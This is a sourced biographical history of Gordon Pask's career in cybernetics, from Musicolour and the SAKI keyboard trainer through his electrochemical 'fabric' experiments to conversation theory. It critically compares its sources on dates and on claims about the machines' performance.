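# Gordon Pask (1928–1996): a career in cybernetics

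## Cambridge, System Research Ltd and the first adaptive machines, 1928–1961

Gordon Pask (1928–1996) was a British cybernetician who built machines that adapted to the people using them. From 1953 until the early 1980s he worked mainly at System Research Ltd, a small private laboratory, where he developed conversation theory, an account of learning as agreement that participants reach and test with each other. He wrote more than 250 papers and six books, many of which even his collaborators found difficult. The theory grew out of his machines, and the first two important ones were a light show for musicians and a trainer for keyboard operators.

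Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and groups. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in his book *Cybernetics* (1948). The field's central idea is feedback, in which a system's results return to its input and alter what it does next. A thermostat, the usual example, turns a boiler on or off according to a room temperature that its own switching has helped to produce. A person reaching for a cup corrects the hand by eye in much the same way, and cyberneticians thought one kind of description could cover both cases. A thermostat follows a fixed rule, but Pask wanted adaptive machines, which change their own settings in response to the person or surroundings they deal with. Since the person is changing too, person and machine have to keep adjusting to each other.

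### School and Cambridge

Pask was the youngest son of Percy Pask, a partner in a wholesale fruit business at Covent Garden, and his wife Mary. He had two brothers about twenty years older, one of whom became a Methodist minister and the other a professor of anaesthetics. According to *Andrew Gordon Speedie Pask*, a biography on the University of St Andrews' MacTutor history of mathematics site, he was so ill as a child that doctors gave him little chance of reaching adulthood.

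Pask's family left Derby, his birthplace, when he was a baby. The Isle of Man is the better supported destination, though some accounts say they moved to the Isle of Wight. *About Gordon Pask* (Glanville and Scott, 2001) gives the Isle of Man. Both men knew him well, as Ranulph Glanville wrote a doctorate under him and Bernard Scott worked with him on conversation theory. The MacTutor biography also gives the Isle of Man, but it lists their article among its references, so it adds little independent support.

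During the Second World War, Pask boarded at Rydal, a Methodist school in North Wales. Bird and Di Paolo, in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, describe a small boy in a double-breasted suit and bow tie who built a detector for rare metals and tried it out in the local mines. Some evenings he slipped away by train to Liverpool, where he said he was helping to produce stage shows. When the headmaster berated him in front of the whole school for this, Pask walked out, announcing that he would speak to his solicitor. Bird and Di Paolo think another story may be fantasy, that the War Office turned down a weapon of his because its effects were too dreadful.

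He next took diplomas in geology and mining engineering. According to MacTutor, he studied geology at Bangor and mining at Liverpool. Glanville and Scott also list both colleges, but Bird and Di Paolo write that he studied both subjects at Liverpool. In 1949 he went to Downing College, Cambridge, to study medicine. He got through anatomy tests by memorising footnotes from *Gray's Anatomy* and impressing the examiners with them. The psychologist Richard Gregory, a Cambridge contemporary, remembered that when Pask had to dissect an arm in an examination, he used a fire axe and smashed the glass table underneath.

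Pask left with a degree in physiology and no medical qualification. MacTutor calls the degree natural science, which is consistent, since physiology is one of the subjects in Cambridge's natural sciences course. Glanville and Scott give a BA in 1952 and an MA in 1954, while other accounts give an MA in 1952. The 1952 degree was almost certainly the BA, because Pask had arrived only three years earlier and Cambridge confers the MA on its own graduates some years after the BA, without further examination.

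How he came to cybernetics is less certain. Bird and Di Paolo say that he read Wiener's book at Cambridge, and cite Pask's 1966 recollection of its "emotional impact" on him. Another version begins with a lecture that Wiener gave at the university in the early 1950s. The book is the safer choice for a first encounter because Pask himself recalled its effect, but he could easily have both read it and attended the lecture. Rosen (2008), in *The control of control*, a study that draws on Pask's archive in Vienna, says instead that work on his light show led him into cybernetics and made him give up becoming a doctor. That seems right about his career, however he first encountered the subject.

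### From musical comedy to System Research Ltd

At Cambridge Pask met the physicist Robin McKinnon-Wood (1931–1995), and they began building machines together, as they would for the rest of their lives. They also put on musical comedies through Sirelelle (Rosen spells it "Sirenelle"), a company they had founded with Valentine Boss, Anthony Forge and Richard Fletcher.

In the Sirelelle days, Pask and McKinnon-Wood worked on a machine to write down a tune as a pianist played it. It failed, partly because the pianist could not keep exact time with a metronome, so they started on a metronome that would follow the pianist. The device estimated where the last bar line had fallen and compared that interval with the spacing of the accented beats. It also kept adjusting what counted as an accent, because a note that is loud in a quiet passage may be soft in a noisy one. McKinnon-Wood later drew the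 moral "that people are cussed and machines are inflexible", and that the machine should be the one to adapt, a principle behind nearly everything the two men built in the 1950s.

System Research Ltd dates from 1953. Glanville and Scott name its founders as Pask, McKinnon-Wood, and their wives, Elizabeth and Sheila, although Elizabeth Poole did not marry Pask until 1956. Other accounts leave out one or both of the women. The firm's first business was selling versions of machines that the two men had begun as undergraduates.

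### Musicolour

The first of these was Musicolour, a light show that responded to a musician. Pask built the first version in 1953, possibly starting the year before. He was interested in synaesthesia, the linking of one sense with another, as when someone hears a chord as a colour. He objected to Disney's *Fantasia* for spreading the belief that such links are the same for everybody. Pask supposed that they were personal, that a performer learned them while performing, and that a machine that learned at the same time might help.

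In Musicolour, a microphone picked up the music, and an amplifier passed it to a bank of filters, each responding to one property of the sound. Pask and Curran (1982), in *Micro Man*, recall six filters: three for pitch, two for rhythm and one for attack (the way a note begins). Bird and Di Paolo put the maximum at eight. The team rebuilt the machine repeatedly over four years, so both figures may be correct. The circuit averaged each filter's output over a short period and sent the result to an adaptive threshold device, which gave a 1 if the signal exceeded a certain level and a 0 otherwise.

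That threshold level drifted towards the average of the incoming signal. When a pianist hammered away in one octave, the signal from that octave's filter at first stood well above the threshold, so the device gave a 1 and the lamps came up. As the phrase repeated, the threshold climbed to the signal's own average, the output dropped to 0 and the lamps went dark, although the pianist was playing as loudly as before. Pask called this boredom, or more plainly habituation, and the only way to get the light back was to play something different. In silence the sensitivity rose until any noise in the room could set off the lamps, and a gain control kept this within bounds.

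The 1s and 0s operated the dimmers, which controlled when light appeared. The light's colour or pattern came from a motor-driven wheel, whose position depended on the filter's setting. Each filter had eight settings. Musicolour changed them during the performance according to how much a filter's output differed from the others' and how long it had been since a given setting was last used. This favoured novelty and brought every setting into use. A new setting also shifted the band of pitch to which the filter responded (or the delay, in the attack and rhythm filters), so the same note could produce one colour early in the evening and another later.

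A player could still teach Musicolour. Pask's notes from 1954 mention a pedal with which the musician could insist on a pairing of sound and light that she liked. With practice, performers learned how the settings changed and could make high notes, for example, go with a particular pattern. Jone Parry, the pianist who worked with Musicolour most, said it was almost impossible to describe this training in terms of loudness or rhythm, and that words like "mood" and "brilliance" worked better. A reviewer at the Hovenden Theatre Club objected that the machine responded to frequency and amplitude, and so interpreted sound and not music. He was right about the circuit, which had no mood detector, but Parry was describing what it was like to play with the machine for months.

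Pask's claims about Musicolour's effect on players rest mostly on his own reports, including some "rough and ready" studies, as he called them, of how light patterns affected playing. He and Curran wrote that performers became addicted to the machine. Rosen found that many people who tried it could not stand the initial uncertainty and gave up. It probably suited a few patient musicians very well. For routine testing, Pask and McKinnon-Wood used a gramophone, because a record plays the same way every time, which let them measure how long the lights took to stop responding.

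Musicolour began at parties and in small venues, and grew into a touring show that needed two vans and five people. In 1954 it accompanied *Moon Music*, a marionette play about a cowboy and a run-down Guy Fawkes who crash on the Moon, at the Boltons Theatre in Kensington. Pask later dated this to 1955, and Bird and Di Paolo follow him, but Rosen found a printed programme for 12 January 1954. On the first night one of the puppets came loose and parts of it fell into the audience. After a week of technical trouble the stage manager left and the show closed. The theatre was paid for until the end of the month, so Pask, McKinnon-Wood and Parry continued with a concert version.

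By then the project was sliding into debt, and Pask thought of adapting Musicolour for juke boxes. A regular engagement at Churchill's Club in London and a new business partner, Cecil Landau, saved the project. Churchill's was small, and the dancers responded to the lights as well as to the band. After a year the show moved to the Locarno in Streatham, a ballroom for several thousand people with a 120-kilowatt lighting rig, where it stopped working in the sense that Pask cared about. The lamps still followed the music, but the dancers had exit signs and much else to look at. They did not respond to the lights, so half of the feedback loop was missing. Pask wrote that in halls big enough to pay, Musicolour became "another fancy lighting effect". It was last used at a London ball in 1957.

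### SAKI

In manuscripts from about 1954, Pask had already described a general device, the "transducer", that would stand between a worker and a job and keep adjusting the flow of information so that the worker was neither overwhelmed nor bored. Musicolour was one example. He called the exchange a "conversation", twenty years before he developed conversation theory.

SAKI, the self-adaptive keyboard instructor, applied the idea to office work. Companies then stored data on punched cards and needed many key-punch operators, most of them women (Hack Education, *Adaptive Teaching Machines*, 2015). The operator worked a Hollerith punch by touch, with one hand. Its twelve keys were the digits 0 to 9, an X and a top key. Each digit took one key and each letter took two. For example, A was the top key and 1, and J was X and 1.

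The trainee sat in front of a display with four lines of twenty-four characters to punch, and an array of small lamps in the same layout as the keys. At first, SAKI presented the items of each line in random order at a slow, even pace, and a bright lamp showed which key to press. Each item had its own capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. The capacitor charged from the moment of a correct response until the next item appeared, so a quicker answer left a larger charge. After all four lines, the charges were a rough record of which items the trainee found easy or hard.

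SAKI then repeated the line with the slowest average response. This time the charges controlled how each item appeared. If an item's charge was high, the trainee got less time and the lamp's light was dimmer and briefer. If she then made mistakes on that item, the lamp came back and she got more time.

The time limit also affected how long the capacitor charged. If, for illustration, the interval is 2 seconds and the trainee answers after 0.8, the capacitor charges for the remaining 1.2 seconds. If the interval is shortened to 1.2 seconds, the same response time leaves only 0.4 seconds of charging. The trainee has to answer faster just to stay at the same level, and if she cannot, the falling charge makes the item easier again. This is feedback, as in a thermostat, except that the level it settles at changes as the trainee improves.

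Pask's prototype raised or lowered the difficulty of a whole line together, according to the trainee's average performance. This was a fault, because the task kept becoming too hard and then too easy, and trainees' results swung back and forth. Someone who is quick on 7 and lost on 3 has a middling average, but no single setting suits both keys. Making the whole line harder causes performance on 3 to collapse, which lowers the average, while making it easier leaves 7 tedious. With separate adjustment for each item, trainees went through plateaus but could reach a stable state with no lamps and the same time limit for every key.

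Bird and Di Paolo report that SAKI could bring a novice to expert speed, between 7,000 and 10,000 key depressions an hour, in four to six weeks of two 35-minute sessions every working day, or about 23 to 35 hours of practice. They put the saving in training time over other methods at 30 to 50 percent and call this conservative, but the figure comes from a 1982 retrospective by Pask, SAKI's inventor. Gaines, who was also working on adaptive training, described Pask's card-punch machine in 1967 but named a 1964 study by Hudson as the only major experiment reported up to then. Hudson found that training tended to go better when the difficulty stayed in the middle of the operator's range. This finding gives some support to the principle behind SAKI but does not show how much time SAKI saved.

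The best-known testimonial is harder to accept. Stafford Beer, a management cybernetician and a friend of Pask's, had never touched a key punch and could not type. He wrote that after forty-five minutes on SAKI he was punching eight keys a second, as fast as an experienced operator. That is 28,800 keys an hour, while the top expert rate is about a third of that, or fewer than three keys a second. Some gap is to be expected, because an expert's hourly rate allows for fatigue and pauses and a short burst does not. Bird and Di Paolo suggest that Beer was probably doing single-key exercises, but this may make the claim less plausible. Beer described the digits appearing one at a time in a little window, and a person needs some tenths of a second to see a digit and choose a key. Eight keys a second leaves only an eighth of a second for each. Beer may well have learned the layout of the keys in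 that session, which would itself be impressive, but the speed is surely a mistake.

### Paying for the work, 1956–1961

Nightclubs had kept Musicolour going, but from about 1956 the money came from teaching machines. The electronics firm Solartron became involved through Musicolour, which its employee Chris Bailey had used. Bailey then commissioned and partly designed EUCRATES, a machine shown at a physics exhibition in 1957. Pask and Curran say that about a dozen were marketed, chiefly for adaptive teaching. Solartron also owned the American patent behind SAKI, Pask's *Apparatus for assisting an operator in performing a skill*. The British application dates from 18 May 1956, and the American patent was granted on 16 May 1961. Pask is the only inventor named on the American patent, although Bird and Di Paolo say that Elizabeth Pask and McKinnon-Wood were joint applicants in 1956.

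In 1961 the rights to sell SAKI were bought by Cybernetic Developments, which Glanville and Scott list among the firms with which Pask was closely involved. The company leased or sold fifty machines, though some customers apparently displayed theirs rather than training people on them. Given the demand for operators, that figure fits better with Bird and Di Paolo's verdict that SAKI trained people very well but made limited money than with Rosen's description of it as a commercial success. Horwood (1993), in *Does interactivity require multimedia*, was still discussing a version of SAKI as a current touch-typing tutor.

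System Research became a non-profit organisation in 1961, according to Glanville and Scott, but The Independent's obituary of Pask describes it as non-profit from its foundation in 1953. The later date is much more likely, because in the intervening years the firm hired out a light show to nightclubs and looked for a way into the jukebox business.

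## Chemical devices, international colleagues and a London doctorate, 1956–1968

Pask built Musicolour to receive only sound, through a microphone, and SAKI to receive only key presses. In the second half of the 1950s he tried to make a machine that would develop its own input channels, by growing it from iron in a dish of liquid.

### The search for a fabric

Pask worked on this with Stafford Beer (1926–2002), the enthusiast for SAKI, whom he had met in the early 1950s. Beer worked at United Steel in operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations run, and had persuaded the company to set up a cybernetics group in Sheffield. Bird and Di Paolo suggest that the two men grew close partly because both were struggling to interest businesses in cybernetics. They also shared a problem that came from the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby.

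In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby had described ultrastability. An ordinary regulator keeps some quantity within limits by a fixed rule. An ultrastable machine also changes the rule, at random if necessary, whenever the quantity goes out of bounds, and keeps changing it until the quantity comes back. It can recover from faults its designer never imagined, such as a reversed wire. But it can only choose among settings the designer built in, and Beer and Pask wanted to get past that restriction.

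Ashby's law of requisite variety made the limit look serious. Variety means the number of different states something can be in, and a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. If ten disturbances each call for a different response and the controller has only six responses, it will fail to correct at least four of them. A steelworks can go wrong in more ways than anyone can list, so nobody could wire up an adequate controller part by part. Beer proposed starting with a material that already had enormous variety, which he called a "fabric", and then constraining it. He ruled out electronics because engineers have to specify circuits in detail.

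Beer tried living things instead. In 1956 he had devised games in which children solved simultaneous equations without knowing it, guided by coloured lights that responded to their moves. He attempted something similar with mice, using cheese as the reward. He and Pask considered social insects too, but never experimented with them. Beer then tried *Daphnia*, tiny freshwater crustaceans. He put iron filings in their tank, and once the animals had eaten them, he could influence the colony with electromagnets and measure the electrical effect. But the *Daphnia* did not eat all the filings, and the surplus eventually disrupted the colony.

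Beer also tried *Euglena*, a single-celled pond organism that responds to light and so needed no filings. He kept millions of them in a tank, with a lamp for input and a light sensor for output, but complained of their "distressing tendency to lie doggo". He moved on to whole pond ecosystems, whose responses were too ambiguous to control anything. The tanks had enough variety, but Beer could not influence and measure them well enough to use it. Pask's chemical devices had an advantage here, because he could influence and measure his material through the same electrodes.

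### Iron threads

Pask put several small platinum electrodes in a dish of acidic ferrous sulphate solution and connected them to a supply that could deliver only a limited total current. At the more negative electrodes, iron ions picked up electrons and became solid metal. The metal grew as a thread along the path where most current flowed. Iron conducts much better than the solution, so the thread drew more current along that path and kept growing.

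Meanwhile the acid dissolved iron wherever too little current passed to replace it. A thread put out fine branches in many directions, and most disappeared, leaving the one that followed the strongest current. If two paths were about equally good, the thread could fork. Because the total current was limited, neighbouring threads competed for it, although unstable neighbours sometimes merged. Each thread also changed the voltages at the electrodes, and so the conditions in which the next one grew.

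This gave the networks a crude memory. If an experimenter grows a network under one pattern of currents and then switches to another, the first network begins to dissolve and a second one forms. If she switches back, the first network tends to regrow, presumably because remnants of it remain. The longer it had been growing stably, the more slowly it breaks down and the faster it returns. Bird and Di Paolo call this an elementary form of learning, which is fair if learning means only that past conditions affect present behaviour.

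To train a dish, Pask rewarded it with more current when it produced the response he wanted. More current allowed more iron to grow, so structures that helped produce the response tended to survive and spread, while the acid removed much of the rest. Pask did not specify what shape these structures should take.

He also used the chemistry on stage. According to Rosen, in about 1956 or 1957 Pask connected dishes of this kind to Musicolour and added an indicator that changed colour with acidity. The music controlled the current, which altered the acidity around the electrodes, and Pask projected the coloured patterns that formed in the liquid.

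### The "ear"

Beer often came down to London and worked through most of the night with Pask. On one of these nights, in 1956 or 1957, they were discussing how the threads responded to unexpected changes. Pask had already put barriers in the dishes and found that threads grew over them. Now the two men cut pieces out of the threads and turned the current back on. The gap moved from the anode to the cathode until it closed.

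Pask and Beer were excited, but thought that a cut was a fairly trivial disturbance. Pask then asked what would happen if the cell had to respond to sound to survive. Sound could in principle shake the iron-salt solution in the dish. They connected one or more electrodes to instruments that would show an electrical response, and arranged to reward a response with extra current. Towards dawn they trailed a microphone out of an upstairs window into Baker Street to pick up the traffic. Beer leaned out of the window, and Pask, watching the cell, said, "It's growing an ear."

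This story rests on Beer's memory. He published it in 2001, more than forty years later, when he could no longer recall exactly how they had rewarded the cell. It is also unclear how the sound reached the liquid. If the microphone's electrical signal went straight to the electrodes, the cell was responding to electricity, and "ear" overstates what it grew. The response may also have grown simply because traffic gets louder towards dawn. Something in the dish evidently impressed two people who knew the apparatus well, but the anecdote cannot establish more than that.

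Pask's own report is better evidence, because he published it in 1959 and it describes a specific test. He grew a network that responded to a 50 Hz tone and, with further training, learned to distinguish it from a 100 Hz tone. He also reported growing one structure that detected magnetism and another that was sensitive to differences in acidity. Bird and Di Paolo take these results from his paper "Physical Analogues to the Growth of a Concept". However, they cite pages 162 and 262 for quotations from it, while the paper runs from page 877 to 922. *Gordon Pask Publications* (2023), a bibliography, lists another 1959 paper, "Artificial Organisms", on pages 151 to 170. At least one of the quotations probably comes from that paper, and the frequency results may too.

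The choice of tones is a little awkward because British mains electricity alternates at 50 Hz, and equipment that converts it to direct current commonly leaves a ripple at 100 Hz. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to show that the cell was not picking up stray mains current. Bird and Di Paolo knew of no independent replication.

Pask's aim is still unusual, whatever one thinks of the data. Beer believed that the cell might have been the first device to find a filter useful for its own survival and build it into itself. *Metasensor* (2024), a proposal for robots that evolve their sensors while they operate, describes Pask's attempts as "remarkable but unique" and finds that little has followed apart from Adrian Thompson's work on evolving electronic hardware. In 1997 Thompson reported using a process modelled on natural selection to produce a circuit that told 1 kHz from 10 kHz without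 the timing components an engineer would have used. Another such experiment, by Layzell, produced an "evolved radio", which Bird and Di Paolo consider probably the first device since Pask's to form a new kind of sensor.

### Namur and Teddington, 1958

In September 1958 Pask attended the second International Congress on Cybernetics in Namur, Belgium, contributing a paper on teaching machines and another called "The Growth Process in the Cybernetic Machine". Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist who had just opened a cybernetics laboratory in Illinois, heard from other participants that he and Pask had submitted similar papers, and searched the streets of Namur for him. Von Foerster remembered finding a "leprechaun in a black double-breasted jacket", smoking through a long cigarette holder and politely answering questions from every side.

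Two months later, from 24 to 27 November, the National Physical Laboratory at Teddington held a symposium on the "Mechanisation of Thought Processes". Pask presented "Physical Analogues to the Growth of a Concept", in which he argued that the growth of metal in a solution could represent the growth of a concept. The frequency experiment illustrates this idea, because a network that responds to one tone and not another has sorted its surroundings into two classes using a structure that nobody designed.

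Warren McCulloch was persuaded. An American neurophysiologist, he had chaired the Macy conferences, where much of early cybernetics took shape. He wrote that Pask's "gadget does work" and that it could "take habits" by a mechanism the philosopher Charles Peirce had proposed in the nineteenth century. Oliver Selfridge, an American pioneer of machine pattern recognition, counted it as the second working example of a machine that built another machine electronically, without physical motion. Both men were well qualified, and their endorsements are useful support for the threads' growth and memory, but neither mentions sound in his surviving remarks.

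### The Biological Computer Laboratory

Von Foerster invited Pask to his Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL), part of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Rosen dates the invitation to 1959, which fits with the meeting at Namur the previous autumn. The laboratory had opened on 1 January 1958, according to Müller's *A Brief History of the BCL* (2000). The US Air Force and Navy were its main backers, and its staff had almost no teaching duties in the first decade. Müller lists Pask among the visiting research professors up to 1965 but does not date the individual visits. Pask did not move to America, and in 1960 he still gave System Research in London as his address. Ashby, whose problem had started the search for a fabric, took a permanent professorship at the BCL in 1961.

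At Illinois Pask continued his electrochemical experiments and wrote joint papers with von Foerster. The two stayed in touch after his visits, and Pask's last paper, *Heinz von Foerster's Self Organization, the Progenitor of Conversation and Interaction Theories* (Pask, 1996), described a collaboration of "more than three decades". Von Foerster thought Pask a genius and explained why in a memoir, *On Gordon Pask* (von Foerster, 2001). He was struck that Pask could see the answers to problems for which he himself needed a computer, an ability he described as "a faculty for which I have no organs".

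At the time of these visits, Pask was working out what his dishes implied for the people who studied them. *The Natural History of Networks* (Pask, 1960) covers any set of connected physical things whose activity can be measured, including a marsh or a colony of micro-organisms. Pask argued that an observer who wants to use such a network's ability to organise itself has to study it as a natural historian would. An engineer normally decides in advance what to measure, but if she measured only how a dish responded to voltage, she could miss that it had begun to respond to sound. The engineer therefore has to keep experimenting and revising her idea of what counts as a signal. This makes it hard to predict what a dish will do and even harder to write a specification for one.

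Pask also tried to study evolution without the chemistry. "A Proposed Evolutionary Model", published in a volume co-edited by von Foerster, used cellular automata to simulate evolution, according to the summary in Paul Pangaro's *Pask Archive* (2013). A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which changes state according to a rule about its neighbours. Anyone with the rule and the starting pattern can reproduce a run, which was never possible with the threads Pask grew in a dish.

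### *An Approach to Cybernetics*

Pask's first book, *An Approach to Cybernetics* (1961), is 128 pages long and has a preface by McCulloch. Its eight chapters run from the background of the subject through learning, control and biological controllers to teaching machines and industry. It is much clearer than his later books, though Glanville, after thirty-five years in the field, still had to read it in short sections. Beer apparently credited the book's clarity to von Foerster's editing and told people to look at the acknowledgements for confirmation. *Ranulph Glanville on Gordon Pask’s “An Approach to Cybernetics”* attributes this story to Beer's widow, Allenna Leonard.

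The book's most distinctive argument is that a system can be called self-organising only in relation to a particular observer. Pask defined an observer as a person, animal or machine that can learn about its environment and is driven to reduce its uncertainty about events there. In his account, an observer predicts only a simplified picture of the real world, which is "unknowable in detail". The same assembly may therefore be self-organising for an observer who has to keep changing her frame of reference to make sense of it, but not for one with different aims. Pask described repeatedly changing the frame of reference as a way in which observers "converse" with a system.

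Glanville thinks these passages anticipated second-order cybernetics, which counts the observer as part of the system described, by more than a decade. To show this, he sorted quotations from the book under his own headings. He took the absence of such headings in Pask's book as evidence of how far ahead Pask was, though it could as easily be evidence of Glanville's hindsight. Still, Pask says quite directly in the passage on self-organisation that the term describes a relation between an observer and an assembly, and readers can see this without any later theory. Pask also repeatedly wrote as if from the position of an all-knowing observer, against whose view everyone else's partial pictures could in principle be checked. This fits Glanville's case less well, and Glanville himself pointed it out as a limitation in Pask's thinking.

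In the same book Pask discussed the Perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's trainable network for recognising patterns. In its simplest form, such a network multiplies each input *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes the weights but not the list of inputs. Pask accepted that the Perceptron learned slowly, but thought it would be valuable where nobody knew in advance what the machine should recognise. Pask meant his dishes to change the list of inputs too. If the 1959 results are right, training could add a new kind of input, such as sound or magnetism.

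### The doctorate and the end of the chemical work

Pask took a PhD in psychology at University College London in 1964, supervised by Aimable Robert Jonckheere. His thesis, *An Investigation of Learning under Normal and Adaptively Controlled Conditions*, compared, as its title indicates, ordinary learning with learning in which the conditions were adjusted to the learner. SAKI also adjusted conditions to the learner, and the lack of such a comparison had been the main weakness in the case for it.

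By then the chemical work was over or nearly so. Accounts date its end to between the early and mid-1960s. Peter Cariani, who wrote about the devices in the 1990s, thought the work ended because funding bodies turned to symbolic artificial intelligence, which represents knowledge as symbols and manipulates them by explicit rules on a digital computer. By his account, neural networks, evolutionary programming and cybernetics lost support, and System Research came under pressure to take more orthodox digital approaches. Cariani regretted this because he thought devices like Pask's would have "properties radically different from contemporary neural networks".

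He is probably right about the direction of the pressure, but a general shortage of money cannot be the whole explanation. Müller writes that the American military had enormous budgets for basic research throughout the 1960s and that this changed only in the early 1970s. The BCL was still working on nerve networks and teaching machines in 1969, when a table of its research listed no electrochemical work. System Research itself received substantial funds from the US Army and Air Force. Sponsors were evidently willing to fund Pask, though perhaps not for his electrochemical work. A teaching machine has a buyer and a measurable result, but the threads were meant to grow in ways their designer could not predict, which must have been difficult to explain in a grant application.

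The firm's newer projects dealt mainly with people making decisions. George Mallen joined in 1964 to study how detectives conduct investigations. His research led to SIMPOL, a game that simulated a police force. The team reported its results to the Home Office, and Mallen believed they had some effect on police policy.

### The Fun Palace and *Colloquy of Mobiles*

Pask was still interested in the theatre, and in the early 1960s he joined the architect Cedric Price and the theatre director Joan Littlewood in planning the Fun Palace, a place of entertainment and learning that its users could rearrange. Price had known Pask since Cambridge, where Pask once recruited him to throw wooden curtain rings into numbered boxes, first normally, then backwards with a mirror and then blindfolded. Pask wanted to generate probability distributions from which to predict how many people would enlist in the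 Royal Air Force in the year 2000.

*Gordon Pask*, an online encyclopedia article, credits Pask with setting up the Cybernetics Subcommittee for the Fun Palace, which was never built. In 1964 System Research and Littlewood's company, Theatre Workshop, privately circulated his "Proposals for a Cybernetic Theatre".

*Colloquy of Mobiles* was built for *Cybernetic Serendipity*, an exhibition that Jasia Reichardt curated at the Institute of Contemporary Arts in London in 1968. It was a group of large moving figures that signalled to one another with light and sound. Visitors could join in, and the figures turned and danced when someone came near. Musicolour had always needed a person to supply half of the exchange, but these machines could keep one going among themselves. The Colloquy 2018 Project, which set out to reproduce the installation, presents it as an exploration of conversation between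 machines as well as between people.

Mark Dowson and Tony Watts built the figures from Pask's initial idea. Mallen, who helped to install them, remembered that the work "proved popular when it worked, but was a mite unreliable".

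## Brunel, the Open University and conversation theory, 1968–early 1980s

Around the time of *Colloquy of Mobiles*, Pask became a part-time professor of cybernetics at Brunel University in west London. The Independent and MacTutor date the appointment to 1969, other accounts to 1968. He held the chair until his death but kept System Research as his main base. Several people worked or studied at both institutions.

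As a psychology undergraduate at Brunel in the mid-1960s, Bernard Scott thought the subject "a ragbag of disparate topics", taught by people who could not talk constructively to one another. In 1966 he heard David Stewart lecture on cybernetics, and through Stewart he got a six-month placement at System Research. In *On Becoming a Cybernetician*, Scott (2019) recalls spending many hours looking up the references in Pask's latest paper so that he could follow it. After graduating he returned to the firm as a research assistant and studied cybernetics at Brunel as a postgraduate. Michael Elstob, who also worked for Pask at the firm, joined the Brunel department as a lecturer in 1972. Frank George was also a professor there, according to *Frank George* (Elstob, 1998). Ranulph Glanville, an architect, completed his doctorate at Brunel in 1975 with a thesis on how people observe objects.

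From 1974 to 1979 Pask was also a visiting professor at the Open University's Institute of Educational Technology. The university taught adults at a distance and so had a practical interest in how people learn without a teacher present. It awarded him a DSc, a higher doctorate, in 1974. Scott, who wrote Pask's obituary for The Independent, credits Pask, Brian Lewis and David Hawkridge with helping to define educational technology as a discipline.

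### Goals and observers

Glanville observed in *Pask at the Centre* that early cyberneticians studied how a system behaved and left aside what the behaviour might mean or how anyone experienced it. This is good enough for a thermostat. An engineer may say that its goal is to keep a room at 20 degrees, and an accountant may say that its goal is to save fuel, but neither can check by asking the thermostat. A pupil can say what she is trying to do, and she can adopt a different goal or refuse to.

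Pask made this difference the subject of a 1969 paper, "The Meaning of Cybernetics in the Behavioural Sciences", which the *Pask Archive* lists as von Foerster's favourite of Pask's papers. He called a system "taciturn" if an observer has to assert or discover its goal. A "language-oriented" system shares a language with the people around it, so they can ask about its goals or propose new ones, and it can describe its goals to them. By this definition, SAKI treated its trainees as taciturn. Pask had designed it on the assumption that a trainee wanted to get faster, and a trainee who slowed down on purpose to be more careful had no way of telling the machine.

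Second-order cybernetics starts from the idea that an observer who asks about a system's goals becomes a participant in it, and that her questions may change those goals. In a 1974 volume from the Biological Computer Laboratory, von Foerster defined it as the study of observing systems, and first-order cybernetics as the study of observed systems.

In his address "Cybernetics of Cybernetics", von Foerster (1979) credited Pask with also having distinguished two orders of analysis. In the first the observer stipulates the system's purpose, and in the second the observer stipulates his own. Pask's 1969 version was slightly different because it concerned the goals of the system, but the two versions agree when the system is a person and therefore also an observer. Von Foerster presented Pask's distinction as agreeing with his own, without saying that he had got the idea from him. He opened the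 address with a principle of the Chilean neurophysiologist Humberto Maturana, "Anything said is said by an observer." In a later lecture, *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, von Foerster called Pask "Mister Cybernetics", which shows affection and respect but does not establish which of them made the distinction first.

The American anthropologist Margaret Mead, a veteran of the Macy conferences, used the phrase "cybernetics of cybernetics" before von Foerster did. In a 1968 paper, excerpted by the American Society for Cybernetics (2010), she asked why the society could not look at itself as a system with its own requirements and constraints, and when it was likely to need "either death or transformation". In *The purpose of second-order cybernetics* (2004), Glanville regarded this as the originating paper, and in *Living in cybernetics* (2015) he argued that Mead's idea was more general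 than von Foerster's. But Mead was proposing a way for a learned society to run itself, and she offered no theory of observers.

Glanville and Scott call Pask one of the fathers of both first-order and second-order cybernetics. The first claim is generous, since Wiener's book came out a year before Pask arrived at Cambridge. The second has better support. Scott finds the observer's involvement in papers that Pask and von Foerster each published in 1960, spelled out in Pask's and mentioned almost as an aside in von Foerster's. Glanville and Scott were close to Pask, but von Foerster, who had a rival claim, also acknowledged him. Glanville belongs to the next generation. He dates the formation of second-order cybernetics to between about 1968 and 1975, and he finished his doctorate in 1975.

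The contributions are hard to separate much further because these people kept meeting. In 1972 Oliver Wells, who edited a cybernetics newsletter, held what Scott describes as the world's first conference on self-referential systems. The participants were Pask, Maturana, Scott, Gotthard Günther and Dionysius Kallikourdis. Von Foerster could not attend, but he visited System Research and Brunel later that year, two years before he published his distinction.

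### Conversation theory

An observer who has to talk to a system to find out its goals needs a way to tell whether they have understood each other. Pask developed conversation theory to provide one. He wrote in 1973 that it "emerged from experiments, perceptual motor learning, group interaction and sequential choice" (quoted in Mason, *Making Effective Decisions*, 2025). Perceptual motor learning includes keyboard skills, so SAKI was one of the theory's precursors. Pask set out the theory mainly in two books, *Conversation, Cognition and Learning* (1975) and *Conversation Theory* (1976).

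One of Pask's own examples, the oscillator, shows how the theory works. A weight on a spring bobs up and down. If friction is negligible, the time for one complete bob is

T = 2π√(m/k)

where m is the mass of the weight and k is the stiffness of the spring. Pask would call this relation a topic. A concept, in his unusual usage, is a procedure for bringing the relation about, such as choosing a weight and a spring that will bob once a second. A memory is a procedure for reproducing the concept. A student who can recite the formula but cannot do anything with it does not yet have the concept.

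To find out whether the student understands a topic, the teacher uses teachback, in which she teaches it back to him. He might ask how to make the weight take twice as long, and she should answer that it needs four times the mass. He then asks why, and she has to derive the answer from other topics, for example that a heavier weight accelerates less under the same pull. Pask counted a topic as understood only when the learner could give both an explanation and a derivation. If her account differs from the teacher's, they continue until they agree or can say where they disagree, and the teacher may be the one who has to change his mind. Pask held that if a system really teaches, "it must be able to learn from its student" (quoted in Tilak, Manning and colleagues, 2024, *Gordon Pask's Conversation Theory and Interaction of Actors Theory*).

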